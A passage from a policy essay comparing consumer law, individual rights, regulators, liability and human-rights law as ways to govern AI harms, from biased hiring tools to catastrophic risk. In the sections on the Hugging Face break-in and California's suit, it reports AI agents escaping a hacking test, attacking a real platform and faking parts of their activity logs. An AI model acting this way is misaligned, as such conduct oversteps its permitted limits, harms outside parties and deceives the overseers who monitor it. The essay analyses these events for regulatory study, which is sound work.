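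Consumer law fits these harms because it doesn't depend on a risk tier, a compute threshold or a formal decision about a person. A state generally has to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, alleged deception, saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". Attorneys general can usually demand internal documents before filing a suit, which a grieving parent cannot do.

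The possible sums are also far larger than under the AI laws. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety shortly before these suits (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI may not pay a similar amount, because the courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true, and only eight states joined this action, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

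OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for young users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August, and that states should make policies for the whole industry. It has a point about the industry, since a settlement would bind OpenAI but not a smaller competitor with worse safeguards, and would come years after the first users were harmed. But if OpenAI wants rules for everyone, it has little reason to object to states using their existing laws until those rules exist.

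Europe has also relied on existing law. When Grok's sexualised images spread on X in January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's ban on systems that make such images was still eleven months from taking effect.

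Older law helps the job applicant less because she never bought anything from the model's developer, and the developer told her nothing that could have misled her.

### Do rights enforce themselves?

Supporters of individual rights argue that claimants can enforce these rights themselves, without waiting for a regulator that has enough money and political support. The best evidence is the GDPR, whose rights people have used for more than eight years.

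One person's case can lead to a ruling that applies to companies throughout the EU. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores came from one person who had been refused a loan, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* came from one who had been refused a phone contract. But the SCHUFA ruling came about three and a half years after a German data-protection authority turned down the complaint, and few applicants would pursue a rejection for that long.

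Such cases are also rare. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum collected just over 70 European court judgments and regulators' decisions on automated decision-making. The collection was incomplete, but banks, employers and public bodies make millions of automated decisions every year. Part of the explanation must be that some people don't know software was involved. The narrow scope of Article 22 discourages others from bringing cases.

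People complain about data protection in general much more often, with over 100,000 complaints a year according to the Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR. The median handling time in that review ranged from one to twelve months, depending on the country, which is faster than the GDPR's reputation suggests. But the hardest cases, especially cross-border ones against large technology companies, can take years. The EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases only in 2025.

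The privacy group noyb calculated that on average only 1.3% of cases before the authorities ended in a fine. That figure overstates the problem, because many complaints are minor and many end with the company handing over the data. More seriously, many of the authorities' staff told the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that complaints took up time they needed for investigations of their own. A right to complain can therefore weaken enforcement if the authorities don't get funding for extra staff.

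On this record, individual rights occasionally lead to important rulings but work poorly for routine enforcement, especially against bias that can be seen only by comparing many applicants.

### Do regulators do better?

A regulator can look at everyone's scores, demand test results, examine the model, and act before anyone is hurt. Only a regulator could realistically pursue the engineer's complaint, because no member of the public would know that a test was missing.

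Whether regulators use these powers depends largely on staffing. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research and industrial policy. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that enforcement will also depend on member states appointing authorities and giving them enough resources.

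Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Their criticism is fair, because outside estimates of training compute are too unreliable to replace such checks.

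The Hugging Face break-in shows the same dependence, because the EU's information came from OpenAI, whose models had done the hacking. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The EU may also have received a formal notice, since Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified it under the Act.

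A company's own reports can still be useful if it risks being caught and heavily penalized for lying in them. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover for a misleading answer, and an engineer can anonymously tell the AI Office which answers to doubt. California protects engineers who do this from retaliation, but its penalties for false statements are low compared with the EU's. Korea's ministry will receive safety results from any company that meets its threshold, but the maximum fine is too small to worry a company that trains models at that scale.

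Job applicants and the regulators of hiring tools would do better if they could use each other's evidence. A market surveillance authority could compare the scores of thousands of applicants, but it might never think to examine a particular employer unless someone complained. An applicant could make that complaint, but the AI Act gives her no right to see what the authority finds. Letting her use those findings in a discrimination case would remove the main obstacle to her claim and add little paperwork for the employer.

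## Catastrophic harm and what each design can do about it

The rejected applicant may struggle to prove discrimination, but she knows that an employer turned her down, and a court can help her if she wins. Someone who fears that a model will help a stranger release a pathogen is in a much weaker position, because nothing has happened to her yet, no company has made a decision about her, and she may not survive a release to claim compensation. Laws that sort AI by use also do little about such dangers, but for different reasons.

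### Claimants, timing and money

Courts generally hear claims only from people who are more directly affected by a harm than the general public, so people generally can't sue over a danger that threatens everyone about equally. The rights in AI laws are usually narrower still, since people can demand an explanation or a human review only of decisions about themselves.

There is a good argument for liability in ordinary cases, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and no regulator needs to work out how. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore do some good in advance, even though the lawsuit itself comes too late. This argument fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

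Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $1 trillion, and the developer has assets of $50 billion:

- Expected loss to everyone: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- Expected payment by the developer: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The developer can be made to pay only 5% of the harm it risks, which is its assets divided by the size of the loss. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The 1-in-1,000 chance is invented, but the 5% doesn't depend on it.

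Now suppose a safety programme costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would save the public $500 million a year in expected losses, far more than it costs, but would reduce the developer's own expected payments by only $25 million. Liability alone therefore gives the developer no reason to buy it. Managers may still buy it to protect their reputation or to avoid killing people, but the law adds very little to those motives.

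A developer with $500 billion would face half the loss, so the problem is worst for small developers. Laws with revenue thresholds, such as California's SB 53, mostly exempt these companies, even though liability deters them least.

Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because insurers would charge more to cover a carelessly tested model. But a $1 trillion loss would exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. US law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident up to a limit, beyond which victims depend on Congress for compensation.

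Another remedy, proposed by the law professor Gabriel Weil in 2024, is to award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But this depends on a near miss happening first, and on a court's estimate of how likely the disaster was.

### What tiers by use leave out

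The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in running electricity and water supplies. A company that sells software to keep a power grid stable will therefore have to test it thoroughly. Using a model to help black out the same grid is not on the list, and adding cyberattacks would achieve little, because the attacker would not carry out a conformity assessment and the model's developer never offered it for that use.

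The danger may also come from an ability that has good uses. A model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital's technicians and criminals. A law that classified the model only by the technicians' use would probably put it in the lowest tier.

Timing is another weakness. A provider completes the high-risk checks before putting a system on the market or into service, so a model that stays in the laboratory may never undergo them.

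A use-based law could be drafted more broadly. The EU's new bans on AI-made sexual images, for example, require adequate safeguards even from providers that never intended such output. A similar ban could cover products that reliably give instructions for making weapons. It would be a useful addition, but "adequate" would have to mean something much stricter. A filter that fails once in 100,000 attempts may be good enough for images, but a single failure could be enough to help someone make a pathogen. The ban would also miss models the developer had not yet released.

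### The reply from human-rights law

So far, a right has meant something a person asserts against a company. Human-rights treaties also give people rights against the state, and these can require a government to act before anyone is hurt. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to life. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible over a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip two years after experts had warned of the danger. The court ruled that states must regulate public and private activities that put life at risk.

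*KlimaSeniors v. Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024, concerned a more diffuse risk than a rubbish tip, which endangers an identifiable group of neighbours. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. By 16 votes to 1, the court found a violation of the right to private and family life, which it read as including effective protection from the serious effects of climate change on life and health. Switzerland had set no carbon budget and had missed its earlier targets. The court did not decide whether the right to life also applied.

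The court rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it allowed the association to sue on behalf of people at risk. A case can therefore go ahead even when no individual qualifies to bring it. A group could in principle make the same complaint about a government that knew of a deadly danger from AI and left it unregulated.

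A claim over catastrophic AI risk would be harder to win than the Swiss women's climate case. The court relied on a broad scientific consensus about climate change and on targets that governments had already accepted. Experts disagree much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no treaty sets a limit on the risk. The court also tailored its rule on associations to what it said were the special problems of climate change. Even a successful claim might come too late. The Swiss association first wrote to its government in November 2016, more than seven years before the judgment.

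A win would also bind the state, which could choose how to comply. The most likely result would be an order to regulate properly, which for dangerous capabilities would probably mean imposing duties on model developers. Human-rights law can therefore give a government a reason to adopt model-level duties, but it cannot easily replace them.

National courts sometimes apply human rights to companies indirectly. In November 2024 an appeal court in The Hague held, partly on human rights grounds, that Shell had a duty of care to limit its carbon emissions, but refused to set a percentage reduction. A Dutch court might reason similarly about a developer that ignored a known danger to life. But most leading developers are American, and the United States is not a party to the European Convention.

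### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The human rights court belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature. Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These measures must reflect how severe and likely the effects are and apply throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they must include testing before first use and after significant changes.

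That wording can cover catastrophic harm, because mass death is a human rights issue. But Article 16 also requires governments to consider a system's "context and intended use", and its clause on bans and moratoriums mentions only "certain uses" of AI. A government that followed the article closely could pass a use-based law with the gaps described above.

The convention is weaker for private companies than for public authorities. Governments must apply it to their own AI and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government may either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that the convention creates no new human rights and that non-binding measures can be enough, so a government could arguably meet its obligations on private developers with a voluntary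 code. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who reported on the draft for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, wanted all member states to accept that the obligations apply fully to private companies.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The national security exception could be large for advanced models. A government might say that evaluating a model's ability to attack computer networks is a security matter, even when a private company built the model for commercial reasons.

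The convention's provisions on unreleased models are better drafted than those of many of the AI laws. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention could therefore cover a dangerous experiment even if the developer never meant to sell the model.

None of this binds anyone yet. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't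 count towards the three.

The EU declared at ratification that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so a developer selling in Europe will probably owe little or nothing beyond what the Act already requires. Norway has promised to apply the main obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. At present, the convention gives some support to governments that want to regulate developers, but it puts no duty on any developer. Once it is in force, parties will have to report on how they deal with private companies, which may embarrass parties that do nothing.

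### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good practical test of these laws. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) could hack when the agents escaped the test and attacked the platform. The attack lasted about two and a half days according to California, or four according to other accounts. Nobody appears to have been injured, and the financial damage seems to have been limited, so this was not a catastrophe. But the agents acted without human instructions, and one of the two models behind them was unreleased.

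The rights and tiers described in earlier sections barely applied to it, because no company had made a decision about a person and an internal hacking test is not a listed high-risk use. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim and could sue, but a claim for modest losses would do little to make the next test safer.

| Law | OpenAI's duties before the break-in | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep the models secure | Possible research exemption for the unreleased model; no power to fine until 2 August 2026 |
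| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The developer chooses its own precautions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Possibly safety duties for the released model | Three conditions, which no model is known to meet |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's laws | None | No decision about a person |
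| Brazil and Canada | None | No AI law in force |

The EU had the most relevant duty. Its Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, names four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. Article 55 also refers to systemic risks from a model's *development*, which helps the Commission argue that testing is covered. OpenAI's best reply is the research exemption, but that argument is much weaker for the model it had already released.

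SB 53 applied too, assuming OpenAI had trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. But it would have required a secure testing environment only to the extent that OpenAI had promised one in its own framework. Mission Local reports that at a legislative hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, and that an official from the state's emergency office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

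Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, the break-in could be reportable only under SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers, which New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, define identically. To qualify, an incident must meet three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena were writing in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. Investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so this condition now looks easier to meet.
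- It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking ability but had not planned an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was so far from mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

They object that a company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the conditions hold, although reporting is meant to give the authorities that kind of information. They want companies to report unexpected behaviour, new abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and security failures, even when nobody was hurt. That is reasonable, because a report needs little more than a date and a short description. The law also requires the report to state whether the incident involved internal use,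 according to the text on Counsel Stack, so legislators evidently expected some incidents to happen inside a company.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may well be right, but the bill wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and a shutdown switch is of little use to a company that doesn't know its agents have escaped. An auditor who examined the testing environment beforehand would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

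### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

The unfair competition law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as tightly controlled while ignoring its own internal policies. SB 53 punishes very similar conduct, a developer's failure to follow its published framework. SB 53 may yet become relevant to this case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law.

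Public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine, is the more interesting ground for catastrophic risk. A typical case might be a factory that fouls a town's air. In California, the doctrine covers conditions that harm a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state can sue without naming an individual victim and can ask a court to stop the danger rather than only award compensation. In 2017, a California appeal court used the doctrine to make former sellers of lead paint pay for removing the danger from older houses, including houses where no child had yet fallen ill.

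Public nuisance law therefore addresses the lack of a claimant and part of the timing problem. The prospect of a catastrophe bankrupting the company also matters less, because complying with an order to run safer tests costs far less than $1 trillion. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state considers risky.

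The state will have to show that the danger is continuing and serious. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the last figure is right, OpenAI will struggle to present the break-in as a freak event. OpenAI can reply that a limited attack on one company is not a harm to the public, and that a risk of worse is not yet a nuisance. Courts elsewhere have been wary of expanding public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a large judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products.

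OpenAI also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence, since a company can't excuse harm it causes by pointing to others that do the same, but it is a fair point about policy. A court order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge with no technical staff would have to decide what a safe test looks like. A statute could set the same standard for every developer before the first break-in.

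### Present harms and speculative ones

Critics say that model-level duties favour speculative harms over ones that are already happening. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two co-authors, argued that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Opponents of SB 1047 used similar words for a different purpose. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to the governor, and some technology executives called them science fiction.

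Wiener now says that events have proved the critics wrong. He is partly right, because the critics doubted that AI systems would soon escape their developers' control and do real damage, and that has happened. But the bill was aimed at mass death and crippled infrastructure, and the break-in caused neither. It makes a catastrophe more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. If the loss is $1 trillion, the expected cost is $1 billion a year at the higher probability and $1 million at the lower.

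This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about expensive duties, but not to oppose testing and incident reports, which are among the few ways to find out who is right. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the tests to find little, which would give them better evidence for repealing the duties.

The more practical worry is that legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so work on pathogen risks may leave less of both for protecting job applicants. The usual reply is that one law can address both problems, and the EU's and Brazil's texts each try to do so within a single definition of systemic risk.

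The EU's definition covers both catastrophic harm and discrimination, but the Code of Practice gives priority to four named risks that don't include discrimination. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties that would protect job applicants just before it gained the power to fine model developers. The delay had other causes, so it doesn't prove that one set of duties displaced the other.

Brazil's bill, by contrast, defines systemic risk in terms of rights. That definition works well for harms like biased CV scoring, but the bill doesn't specifically require developers to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A developer could comply by carefully documenting bias without ever checking what information its model can provide about pathogens.

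One law can cover both kinds of harm, but a broad definition isn't enough. Developers will put most of their effort into the risks that a law or code names, so it should name both. The EU could add large-scale discrimination to the Code's list without amending the Act, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies could add weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control to its bill.

Developers can test a general-purpose model for discrimination in its obvious uses, though they would object that they can't test it without knowing how customers will use it. A developer could give its model 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, ask it to score them, and compare the results. This would cost very little compared with a serious evaluation of whether the same model can help make a weapon. The test would not catch bias that came from an employer's instructions, so the employer would still need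 duties of its own.
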